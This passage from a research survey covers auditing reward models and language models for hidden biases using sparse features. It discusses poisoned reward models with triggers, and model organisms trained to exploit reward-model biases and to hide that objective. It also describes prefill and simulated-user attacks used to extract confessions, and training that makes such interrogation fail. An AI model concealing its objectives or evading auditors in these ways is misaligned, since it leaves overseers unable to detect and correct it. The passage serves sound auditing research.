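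This doesn't show that a projection would match the sparse features on Markdown, because length and formatting are different biases and the two teams used different benchmarks. Early layers may also be a better place to remove formatting, because later layers could combine it with content in ways that one direction can't capture. But the projection's side effects were mild, so it's hard to believe that dense directions must fail. A better baseline would project out the Markdown direction at the same early layers, with a strength chosen on separate examples.

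### Detecting altered responses

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* makes a stronger claim for sparse features. It studies changes that reverse a reward model's preference between two responses but are assumed not to change which one people prefer. The researchers paraphrased responses or added sentences commenting on their quality. They also used a trigger in the prompt for a reward model whose developers had deliberately trained it on poisoned data.

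They started from pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly and kept those whose ranking an alteration reversed. Among pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH dataset, paraphrasing reversed 41% of the correct rankings by a Skywork model based on Llama and 38% of those by a smaller one based on Qwen. Added sentences reversed 36% and 33%. These reversals are less clearly errors, because a good answer that ends with a false warning about itself is arguably worse.

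The researchers trained their own autoencoders on HH, with 16,384 features at a middle layer of each reward model. To detect altered pairs, they averaged each feature over the tokens of a response, took the absolute difference between the two responses in a pair, and gave the differences to a small neural network. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of network on differences between average raw activations. The table shows the percentage of HH pairs that each network correctly classified as original or altered, with raw activations first and sparse features second.

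| Reward model | Paraphrases | Added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama (8B) | 50.9 / 94.6 | 68.9 / 93.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen (4B) | 56.1 / 94.9 | 77.5 / 94.9 |
| Beaver (7B) | 54.1 / 92.1 | 78.8 / 95.5 |
| Poisoned model (7B) | 51.4 / 92.7 | 73.6 / 98.2 |

The differences were large, especially for paraphrases. They were smaller on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions likely to elicit false answers, where the Skywork-Llama figures were 68.1% and 85.3% for paraphrases and 98.1% and 100% for added sentences.

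A sparse autoencoder can't add information, since it computes its features from the same activations. It can make the information easier to use, and the researchers attribute the gain to this: in their view, sparse features separate signals that the raw activations mix together. There is a simpler explanation. The two networks also differ in the order of operations:

raw input = average over tokens of h

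sparse input = average over tokens of ReLU(E h + e)

Averaging raw activations lets positive and negative values cancel before the network receives them. Suppose a direction has readings of 4 and −4 on the two tokens of one response, and 0 and 0 on those of another. Both averages are 0, so the raw input doesn't distinguish the responses along this direction. Applying ReLU before averaging turns the −4 into 0, and the averages become 2 and 0. A strong signal on a few tokens therefore survives the averaging. Any nonlinear function applied to each token might have this effect, whether or not its outputs are sparse or interpretable.

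The study's extra baselines do not settle whether the sparse features themselves produce the gain. On the poisoned model, the researchers tried a linear probe on raw activations and a neural network on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. For paraphrases these reached 49.2% and 48.6%, no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that the gain is specific to the sparse features, but both baselines also average before applying any nonlinearity, so they lose the same information. A direct test would use a random encoder of the same size, apply ReLU, and then average, much like the control Zhang and colleagues used for SARM.

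The network may also be detecting GPT-4o's style, since the original responses come from the HH dataset and GPT-4o wrote all of the paraphrases used for training. A network that recognized this style would do very well without detecting anything about preferences. On paraphrases by Claude, the Skywork-Llama detector's accuracy with sparse features fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. That is still much better than the 53.5% for raw activations, but it suggests that the detector relied partly on GPT-4o's style. Accuracy was also slightly higher at earlier layers, which would make sense if the detector depended on wording. The most useful additional test would include paraphrases that did not reverse the preference. If the detector flagged those as well, it would be detecting rewriting and not a fault in the reward model.

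### Restoring the original preference

The researchers tried two repairs based on sparse features. The first, feature steering, almost completely suppresses the 200 features whose values rise most under an alteration. The second, a correction head, leaves the activations unchanged and adds a linear function of the sparse features to the reward. This function is trained to correct the ranking of altered pairs and to stay near zero on original ones. The baseline again subtracts a fixed vector, here five times the average difference between altered and original activations.

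The table shows results for pairs from HH. Each cell gives three percentages: the share of original pairs still ranked correctly, the share of altered pairs restored to the correct ranking, and accuracy on RewardBench 2. Before any repair, the first two are 100% and 0% by construction, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 is 87.0% for Skywork-Llama and 83.0% for Skywork-Qwen.

| Reward model and alteration | Fixed subtraction | Feature steering | Correction head |
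|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama, paraphrases | 93.2 / 8.0 / 87.0 | 85.8 / 29.5 / 81.4 | 93.8 / 20.5 / 87.1 |
| Skywork-Llama, added sentences | 86.5 / 10.3 / 85.1 | 83.9 / 25.2 / 81.3 | 96.1 / 81.3 / 86.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen, paraphrases | 79.8 / 28.6 / 82.9 | 76.8 / 44.0 / 59.6 | 93.5 / 33.3 / 83.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen, added sentences | 47.6 / 40.8 / 16.9 | 74.8 / 60.5 / 57.9 | 93.9 / 95.2 / 82.6 |

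The correction head handled added sentences well, but each repair restored fewer than half of the paraphrased pairs, even though the detection rate was 94.6%. Detecting a rewritten response is evidently much easier than working out what its score should have been. The correction head did better on TruthfulQA, where it restored 52% to 82% of the paraphrased pairs, depending on the reward model.

Even the modest recovery under paraphrase may have little to do with the chosen features. The paraphrasing procedure stops as soon as the preference reverses, so many of the altered pairs probably have reward gaps just below zero, and almost any disturbance would restore the original preference in some of them. The researchers tested this on the poisoned model by suppressing 200 random features instead of the selected ones. Random features restored 34.8% of the paraphrased pairs and selected features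 35.4%, with about equal harm to the original pairs. Selected features restored 50.4% of the pairs with added sentences, against 27.0% for random features, and 95.1% of the pairs with the trigger, against 14.1%. Sparse features isolated a specific planted signal very well, but there is no sign that they isolated whatever makes reward models sensitive to wording.

The researchers also trained the correction head on raw activations and on principal components. In the poisoned model, the sparse head restored 26.6% of the paraphrased pairs, compared with 18.6% for raw activations and 15.4% for principal components. For added sentences, the sparse head restored 92.0%, raw activations 74.9% and principal components 78.5%. The sparse head also preserved more of the original rankings. This comparison is fairer than the one with fixed subtraction because all three heads have the same form and training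 objective. It shows a moderate advantage for sparse features, though the order of averaging could explain some of that advantage.

### The cost of reconstruction

Feature steering lowered Skywork-Qwen's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to about 60%, a loss a developer could hardly accept. The autoencoder's reconstruction error, rather than the suppression of features, may have caused the drop. Like Sun and colleagues' method, this one replaces each activation with an edited reconstruction, so it loses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, even if the auditor suppresses no features.

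Several results in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* support this explanation. The researchers selected features for Skywork-Qwen four times, once for each combination of dataset and alteration. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 59.6%, 57.9%, 59.8% and 58.3%. If particular features were responsible, accuracy would probably vary more, unless the four lists of features largely overlapped.

The losses also depended on the type of task. With the features selected for paraphrases in HH, accuracy on mathematics fell from 73.2% to 37.2%, while accuracy on safety rose from 92.0% to 93.1%. The autoencoder was trained only on HH conversations, so it probably reconstructs activations on safety prompts well and those on mathematics badly. The correction head uses the same autoencoder but doesn't replace the activations, and it left overall accuracy at 83.0%. Running the model on reconstructions without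 suppressing any features would show how much of the loss comes from reconstruction, but the study doesn't include this test.

Sun and colleagues found that replacing the Skywork model's activations with autoencoder reconstructions in layers 0 to 9 changed the reward by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. In later layers, the reconstruction error rose by orders of magnitude and the changes in reward became erratic, so they searched only the first ten layers. Their autoencoders came from the base language model, and they suggest that a reward model's later layers differ more from those of its base. Riggs also found later layers harder to reconstruct, although his autoencoders came from the reward model itself, so using the base model's autoencoders is unlikely to be the only cause.

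A one-point shift is large enough to matter, about the same size as the effect of triple spaces in the newer Skywork model. If both responses in a pair shift by the same amount, the reward gap stays the same, but Sun and colleagues report only changes in single scores. They typically edit three to five layers, so errors could also accumulate.

The gains that Sun and colleagues report on Hard comparisons probably don't come from reconstruction alone. When they chose features for the Skywork model using 100 contrast pairs instead of 500, six of the ten features stayed the same, but Hard accuracy rose by only 1.4 points instead of 9.2. With 50 pairs, only three features stayed the same, and the gain was 0.8 points. Both of these versions also ran on reconstructions, although perhaps at different layers, so the choice of features seems to matter a great deal. This sensitivity may make the method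 less reliable. Sun and colleagues describe performance with 100 pairs as comparable to the default, which is true of overall accuracy but not of the bias they set out to remove.

Auditors can avoid most of this problem by adding the reconstruction error back after the edit, as Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do for ordinary language models. If e = h − ĥ is the error, the edited activation becomes

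h′ = ĥ − Σ zⱼDⱼ + e = h − Σ zⱼDⱼ

With no features selected, h′ equals h and the score doesn't change. Sun and colleagues defend plain reconstruction by arguing that it keeps the edited activation within the space the autoencoder has learned. That could matter for large edits, but plain reconstruction also discards information that the reward model was using. If the error is restored, though, any part of the bias that the autoencoder failed to capture remains in e. An auditor could easily run both versions and compare them with a projection fitted to the same contrast pairs.

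### Comparisons in ordinary language models

Researchers have compared sparse features with simple directions more thoroughly in ordinary language models than in reward models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the labels of sparse features, which should have favored the autoencoders. GPT-4o-mini wrote examples of each concept, and the researchers fit the simpler methods on 144 labeled examples per concept. The test included difficult negatives, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense.

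The table gives the average AUC for detecting a concept and the average score for steering a model to write about it. A language model assigned the steering scores, which range from 0 to 2 and combine the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
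| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference of means performed best at detection, which is why Fein and colleagues chose it for their probes. Most of the sparse features' deficit came from choosing them by their labels. When Wu and colleagues used the labeled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. An auditor with contrast pairs can do the same, so 0.917 is the relevant figure for confirming a suspected bias. It is still slightly below the AUC for a difference of means, which takes much less compute. Word counts did nearly as well, so many of these concepts were easy to recognize from vocabulary alone.

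These results seem to contradict the detection results in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, where raw activations were almost useless. Differences in how tokens are treated may explain part of the discrepancy. Wu and colleagues score every token. They describe their method as taking the highest score in the text, but mention an average in their results section. If they used the maximum, their dense probes could pick up a strong signal on a few tokens, which averaging raw activations tends to hide. The tasks also differ, since a concept such as baseball is much easier to see in a text than the effect of a paraphrase.

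Methods that detected concepts well did not always steer well. The trained probe detected concepts almost as well as the difference of means but was less than half as effective at steering. Using labeled examples to choose sparse features greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. Similarly, an accurate probe on a reward model is not evidence that the model has a bias.

Jørgensen and Hansen present their study as a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They suspected that the features in *AxBench* were poorly labeled, a limitation Wu and colleagues had acknowledged. To get better labels, they took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and matched each tag to the features most active on posts with that tag. For several forums, the matched features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had scored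 about 0.6 in *AxBench*, though prompting still worked better.

When they also stopped selecting features by estimated effect on the model's output, steering became only slightly worse. This suggests that, in their setting, features that matched human labels well usually had the corresponding effect. But they kept only the 50 best matches between tags and features for each forum. Their result shows that an autoencoder contains some features that work well, but an auditor who suspects a particular bias needs a feature for that bias, which may not exist. Wu and colleagues' test is closer to the auditor's situation because it fixes the concepts in advance.

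Jørgensen and Hansen recommend sparse features more for research than for deployed systems. They call steering "controlled damage", useful mainly for confirming that a feature's label describes what the feature does. This is a reason to use sparse features to test an explanation of a reward model's bias, and to be more cautious about leaving the steering in place while the model is used to train an assistant.

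## Audits of models with deliberately planted biases

Riggs could show that his reward model favored "Thank you. No problem!", but not how many other biases he had missed. An ordinary model comes with no list of its biases to check an audit against. Researchers can create one by training known biases into a model and giving it to auditors who don't know what they are. Two rates then become measurable:

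hit rate = planted biases that the auditors report / all planted biases

false-alarm rate = audits that report a bias nobody planted / all audits

Auditors who name 39 of 52 planted biases have a hit rate of 75%, but this means little if they also name hundreds of biases the model doesn't have. False alarms are harder to count than hits because the model may have had other biases before any were planted. Auditing a copy without the planted biases in the same way helps, since anything auditors report about both copies probably doesn't come from the planting.

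The best-known tests of this kind audit a language model, not a reward model. Researchers trained the language model to exploit fictional errors in reward models, and auditors can question it and read its answers. Tests on actual rewards have been narrower. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy injected simulated biases to check one step of their search, and the poisoned reward model in the previous section had a known trigger.

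### Fifty-two fictional biases

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to Python code with camelCase variable names, and lower scores to responses that tell users to see a doctor. A language model wrote articles, memos and chat logs that presented these biases as the findings of a fictional Oxford study. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, using example responses followed by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward. They held out the other five, which the documents described but the later training never rewarded.

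The held-out biases help show whether the model learned 47 separate habits or one general objective. A model that had learned only the habits would not be expected to exploit the other five biases, but on average the actual model exploited them much more often after the later training. It also exploited new biases described in a news article in the prompt, and did so more often when the article attributed them to reward models than when it attributed them to, say, mathematicians. Versions that had never seen the documents did this much less. Marks and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly.

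At first the model sometimes admitted this when asked. To make the audit harder, the researchers made one of the 52 biases a supposed penalty for admitting that RLHF errors affect responses. The reinforcement learning also included attempts to extract a confession.

### Four teams

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. To succeed, a team had to explain why the model ended poems with verses about the poem itself, one of the held-out biases, and name more than 90% of the 52 biases (at least 47).

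Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The samples included 4.5 million sequences of general text, about 450 of which were documents about the supposed biases. The fourth team could only prompt the model. The times in the table show how long a team took to discover that the model had learned about these biases.

| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
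|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | A sparse feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Questioning and sparse features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | Questioning, then a data search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | None | over 14 | over 70 |

One researcher on Team 1 made the discovery after giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." The researcher read through the features most active on the final full stop and, after almost 200, found one that was most active on texts about reward model biases.

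Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its odd behaviors. They found a feature that was active when a response abruptly turned to something else, such as recommending a movie, and looked at features with similar directions. One of these led them to training examples from which the researchers had forgotten to delete a hidden scratchpad. The team used the scratchpad's tag to elicit more odd behaviors, and put the behaviors they had found into a single prompt. The eighth most active feature on that prompt was about reward model biases.

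Team 3 used a prefill attack, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's response and lets the model continue. Their opening imitated a private note about what the model should remember not to mention. Some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms, but a search for the name "Carlos Mendoza" turned up one of the documents first. The name matched by luck, because language models reuse the same few names for fictional people. Marks and colleagues are confident that the planned search would have succeeded almost immediately.

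Team 4 found fewer than 15% of the behaviors and never explained them.

Access to the training data seems to have mattered most. All three successful teams made the decisive discovery in the data, and Team 3 never used the weights it had. But no team had weights without data, so the game does not show whether the model's internals alone would have been enough. Team 4 also consisted of outside researchers, while the other teams worked at Anthropic.

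Team 1's time of 90 minutes is weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders than it looks. The researchers had planned a single team with autoencoders, but split it in two after one member found the documents before most of the others were awake. Team 1's time is therefore that of the fastest member of a larger group, selected after the result was known. The rest of that group became Team 2 and took longer than the team without autoencoders.

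### What the autoencoders added

Marks and colleagues later tested whether Team 1 had needed the autoencoder. They used a small language model to rank the training documents by similarity in meaning to Team 1's sentence, and a document about the supposed biases came 20th. Because this search found the document without using the audited model, Team 1's feature may have simply picked up texts about badly behaved AI systems.

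The autoencoder did better when the auditor started from an example of the behavior. Searching the data for text similar to a recipe with misplaced chocolate brings up other recipes, but while the model wrote such a recipe, features about reward model biases were active along with those about cooking. The researchers also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. On 100 ordinary questions, 83 of about a million features were active on this marker more than 90% of the time. An auditor could easily read 83 features, and two of them were about reward model biases. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these tests, and they thought of checking the marker only after seeing one of the bias features active there.

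The role of these features is less clear. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that switching them on and off showed that they caused the chocolate bias. The claim in the full study is weaker. Steering with the features had large effects, but for some biases strengthening a feature made the biased text less likely, and the researchers could not explain why. An auditor could therefore conclude that a feature was involved in the behavior, but not that the feature promoted it.

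Some behavioral attacks also worked. With Team 3's opening, 11% of continuations mentioned RLHF or reward models, even though the training had included attacks of this type. When the model wrote both sides of a conversation, the simulated user revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of cases and the assistant in 0.2%. When it continued descriptions of an assistant outside any conversation, 11.4% of the continuations contained such information.

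Both kinds of method probably benefited from documents that spelled out every bias, because the documents gave the model sentences to repeat and made the features easy to label. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may work less well when a behavior comes from many scattered influences in the data, which is how real reward models usually learn to prefer longer responses.

### A replication in which questioning failed

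Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and released the resulting model, as described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. (A "model organism" is a model that researchers train to have a known fault.) The replication used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. Like the original model, the new one exploited the held-out biases.

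A further round of training the model not to confess worked better than it had in the original game. After this round, an automated interrogator that could write the start of the model's responses obtained almost no confessions, even when the researchers told the interrogator the secret. Two attacks that had worked before this round also failed: having the model write the user's side of the conversation and having it continue a description. The success rates in the original game therefore depended on how thoroughly its researchers had trained the model to conceal its objective.

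The researchers then tried a public sparse autoencoder for the original Llama model, which had not been trained on the documents. They added up each feature's values on the marker that opens the assistant's turn and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One, feature 30277, was active when the model exploited a bias, such as by quoting a country's population, adding needless decimal places, recommending a movie or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the documents' descriptions of the biases.

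Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did not run an auditing game and say they don't know whether this feature would have helped an auditor. It might not have, because in the original model it is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so its usual label would not have led an auditor to think of reward models. The feature may respond to populations and decimal places because they also resemble technical text, but that doesn't explain why it responds to movies and voting. Running the same responses through the original Llama model would show how much of the feature's activity comes from the planted objective.

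### Comparing a model with its predecessor

An auditor who also has the model from before the training can look for what changed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this with logits, a language model's raw scores for possible next tokens. For a token v after a text x, they compute

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the trained model − logit of v in the original model

They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each position they list the 100 tokens with the largest increases, then rank all tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear in. A token can rank high this way even if the trained model would almost never write it in those texts.

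On the Llama replication, the top tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. Variants of "AI" filled the first four places, followed by "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one of the biases. "Chocolate", "atomic" and "decimal" also ranked high. The top tokens varied with the choice of texts. Spanish or multilingual texts produced words for colors, which match a held-out bias about Spanish responses, and school mathematics problems produced tokens related to a bias about expressing probabilities as odds.

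This is an impressive result for a method that neither prompts the model nor examines its activations. But the matching tokens identify topics rather than biases. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know where to look, but not that reward models supposedly penalize one particular feature of the language. The researchers also had the full list of biases when they matched tokens to them, and an auditor without it would have to guess which tokens matter. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as a first pass that suggests where to investigate further.

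### A bias that nobody planted

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted simpler biases that were harder to notice. They instructed a small Llama model to name owls as its favorite animal, or Fanta as its favorite soda. They then trained a copy without the instruction to match the first model's token probabilities on continuations of number sequences. The copy acquired the preference even though the training text never mentioned owls or Fanta, and it rarely showed the preference on unrelated topics.

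Two automated auditors examined each model in 30 sessions. One was Petri, an agent that holds many short conversations with a model, and the other was the investigator from AuditBench, a benchmark described below. The researchers then amplified the bias by training a small add-on to make the original model imitate the biased one. The add-on is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly captures the strongest and most consistent one. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which the auditor named the right preference before and after amplification.

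| Planted bias | Petri | AuditBench investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Owls | 37 / 70 | 13 / 30 |
| Fanta | 33 / 100 | 17 / 67 |

The amplification clearly helped, but some of its success may depend on how the researchers planted the biases, because the add-on affects the model in much the same way as the original instruction did. Talaei and colleagues note that amplification may work less well on biases planted by other means.

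The auditors also reported a bias in favor of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted, in roughly 25% of sessions for both the owl and the Fanta models. This wrong answer was the only conclusion in about 60% of those sessions, or about 15% of all sessions. Before amplification, Petri identified the planted preference only slightly more often than this wrong one came up.

An auditor who accepts any bias that appears in even one session will make many mistakes. If a false finding has a 25% chance of appearing in each independent session, the chance that it appears at least once in ten is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The researchers instead report the share of sessions that reach the same conclusion. This is better, but repetition alone doesn't prove a finding true. The nuclear energy bias recurred more consistently than the AuditBench investigator's correct findings did before amplification.

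The 25% is also not a false-alarm rate for unbiased models, since every model in these audits had a planted bias. Petri was told that the model had a hidden preference and asked to name it, which may have raised the figure by giving Petri little reason to report finding nothing. The finding may also be partly true, because the original Llama model could itself favor nuclear energy. Talaei and colleagues had that model and could easily have checked this by auditing it in the same way.

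### Benchmarks for auditing tools

Several benchmarks from 2026 compare internal and behavioral tools on the same planted behaviors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 behaviors, such as sycophantic deference or opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess to it. An automated investigator then audited the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools were behavioral and used other language models to write varied prompts for the audited model. The investigator did better on models trained on documents than on models trained on demonstrations, so the original auditing game may have planted its bias in one of the ways that are easier to detect.

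The results in *Pando* (2026) are more discouraging for internal tools. The researchers trained models to follow a hidden decision rule, such as one for whether to buy a car, and asked an agent to predict each model's decisions in new cases. To isolate what an internal tool adds, they showed the agent some of the model's earlier decisions, either alone or with the tool's output on the same cases. They call their results negative and argue that tools that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in real audits.

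That argument assumes the trained models are otherwise normal, but Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that the training had damaged them. The released *Pando* models kept only 86% of the original model's conversation quality score, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Retraining 80 of these models with DPO restored much of what they had lost. The logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into likely next tokens, tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most general ability. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some internal tools may work better on less damaged models.

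Another, more realistic test used 163 versions of a Llama model, each of which had learned one of three biases in medical questions: favoring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. A language model acting as auditor saw ten biased answers and then had 15 turns to investigate. Each use of an internal tool took two turns. A judge rated the auditor's explanation from 1 to 5.

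Internal tools helped the auditor more with some biases than with others. For race, the auditor did better with each of the three tools: sparse features, tokens read from the activations, and steering the model toward honesty. For age, steering lowered the score by 0.21. Purely behavioral audits did better when a model mentioned the bias more often in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). All 163 models had a planted bias, so these scores measure correct detections but not false alarms.

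General ability also correlated with the results, but in opposite directions for the two biases. Among the models with the race bias, more relevant tokens appeared in the activations of those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among the models with the gender bias, fewer appeared in the activations of those that conversed better (−0.40). *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) similarly concludes that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers train the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that a tool's benefit on planted behaviors may not transfer to naturally occurring ones. A ranking of tools based on a single set of planted biases is therefore not very reliable.

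### What carries over to a reward model

A scalar reward model returns only a number, so auditors cannot question it or use prefill attacks, simulated users or written reasoning. Those methods account for much of the behavioral success in the studies above. Questioning failed in the Llama replication because the model had learned not to discuss its objective, but that obstacle doesn't apply to a scalar reward model. If it favors chocolate, it will score the recipe with chocolate higher whenever an auditor submits the right contrast pair, though the difficulty is thinking to test for chocolate.

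Searching the training data is still useful, but preference data will rarely contain a document that explains the bias, so auditors would have to look for patterns in the annotators' choices, as the commenter on Riggs's post did by counting URLs. Sparse features would probably be less revealing for the same reason. In the auditing game, chocolate in a recipe where it didn't belong activated a feature labeled as related to reward model biases, because the model had been trained on documents describing them. In a reward model trained only on comparisons, it would more likely activate a feature for chocolate itself, and the auditor would still have to ablate that feature.

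Diff Mining can't compare a reward model with the language model it came from, because the reward model produces a score and the language model produces logits. A developer with two successive versions of a reward model could score the same pairs with both and read the pairs whose reward gap changed most. This would reveal changes between the versions, but not biases they share.

The lesson about false alarms applies here, since language models that propose biases from scored responses may also favor familiar answers. Auditors of reward models can test each proposal on new contrast pairs, so a false alarm should waste little more than the time spent on the test. None of these benchmarks measures how often false alarms survive this step. To do that, researchers would have to plant biases in some reward models by altering the preference labels, leave others unaltered, and give both to auditors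 who don't know which is which.

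## Using internal features and examples together

An auditor with access to a reward model's weights can use sparse features and scored examples in the same audit. Features can point to attributes that nobody would have thought to test, but their labels are often unreliable. Contrast pairs directly measure the effect of an attribute the auditor already has in mind, though a careless edit can change other attributes too.

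### Three ways to combine them

Auditors can use features to form a hypothesis, then test it on new examples. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* opens with such a test case, a response the researchers wrote by hand after looking at features that affected the reward. The examples should be new because the texts that made a feature look important aren't independent evidence of its importance.

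Peng and colleagues explain why unreliable features can still help auditors discover concepts. Once an auditor has put a concept into words, a person or a language model can label texts for it without the activations. A feature that misses half of all URLs still gives the auditor the idea of testing URLs. Peng and colleagues cite work on news headlines in which sparse features produced more statistically significant hypotheses about what attracts readers than prompting a language model did. They acknowledge that some researchers care more about acting on known concepts, and that sparse features may eventually do well at that too. Sparse features may not have the same advantage in discovery for reward models, since Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found them less fruitful than their example search.

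Auditors can also start from examples and use features to locate the cause. For the triple spaces, they could run the reward model on both versions of each response, list the features whose values differ most consistently, and ablate them. Sun and colleagues found their Markdown features from pairs this way. This step adds little evidence of the bias, which the scores have already established, but it gives auditors a target for repair and may suggest related tests. If the feature for triple spaces were also active on tabs and blank lines, auditors would test those next.

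Finally, features can help check the contrast pairs. If a rewriting model was supposed to make responses friendlier, but a feature for apologies also becomes active in most of the rewrites, the measured effect is partly due to apologies. This check can detect only changes that the dictionary has features for. In *RewardExplainer*'s cattle example, the edit added a correct statement, and the dictionary may have no feature for correctness.

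*BiasReducer* builds a similar check into training. Its sparse encoder has one feature for each named attribute, such as length or confidence, and learns the direction of the length feature from rewrites that lengthen or shorten a response. A separate term in the loss captures changes that all the rewrites share, so that the length feature doesn't include them. The method then adjusts the reward model's output weights. Across five reward models, this raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with about 57% for the better of two retraining methods.

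### Finding hypotheses in the preference data

Auditors can also look for hypotheses in the preference data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on pairs of responses and checked which features predicted the annotators' choices. They did not use a reward model's activations, so their results describe what a reward model could learn from a dataset. An auditor still has to test whether a particular model learned it.

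An embedding model first turns each response into a vector of 1,536 numbers that reflects its meaning. For each pair, the researchers subtracted response B's vector from response A's and trained an autoencoder on the differences. Its dictionary had only 32 features, about four of which were active per pair. They left out the ReLU, so values can be negative. For a feature that tracks emoji, a value of 2 means A has more emoji, −2 means B does, and 0 means the responses don't differ in emoji use. With a ReLU, the autoencoder tended to learn two features for the same attribute, one for each response.

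GPT-5 then described each feature based on five response pairs for which the feature had large values, and GPT-5-mini judged which response fit the description better in 300 other pairs. The researchers kept a feature only if these judgments correlated significantly with the feature's values, after correcting for testing many features.

They estimated each feature's effect on the annotators' choices with a logistic regression:

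P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in length, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. σ is the same function that converts a reward gap into a predicted preference. Including ℓ prevents the effect of length from being attributed to a feature that tends to occur in longer responses. If α and ℓ are zero and β is 0.5, raising z from 0 to 1 raises the predicted preference for A from 50% to 62%.

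Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the features they found and the change in predicted win rate, in percentage points, for a response with each feature. LMArena is a public site where users compare chatbots. PRISM and Community Alignment consist of conversations about values.

| Dataset | Attribute | Change in win rate |
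|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 |
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The HH result fits Riggs's finding that a reward model trained on the same dataset penalized "I don't know". Features from the reward model and features from its training data pointed to much the same preference, so either finding is less likely to be an artifact of one autoencoder.

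The result for sustainability is more surprising, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. The example pairs suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users asked. A reward model could still learn to penalize every mention of it, even in answers to questions about the environment. That would be a spurious preference, and an auditor could test for it with contrast pairs on prompts where sustainability matters.

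Preferences also conflicted between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring named personality traits, similarly found that other datasets favored politeness but general arena data did not. Even within Community Alignment, where most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. An auditor who uses human choices to judge whether a preference is spurious therefore has to specify which people's choices they are using.

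### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues note that their features correlate with the annotators' choices but may not have caused them. A reward model can learn the correlation whether or not it is causal.

To test whether the features were useful, the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values on the refusal feature. In most of these pairs, users had preferred a response that complied with a harmful request to one that refused. A reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. With the reversed labels it scored 46.2%, and its accuracy on the other parts barely changed. The original labels on these pairs had clearly caused much of the low safety score. The researchers could test whether the autoencoder was necessary by having a language model choose the pairs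 from their text, as Shi and colleagues did for comparison with SAFER.

The features capture more of what a reward model learns on some datasets than on others. Their average AUC for predicting annotators' choices was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over chance on LMArena but only 30% on HH. A list of features for HH therefore leaves out most of what a reward model can learn from that dataset. Some of the missing information is probably legitimate, such as whether the response is correct for the prompt.

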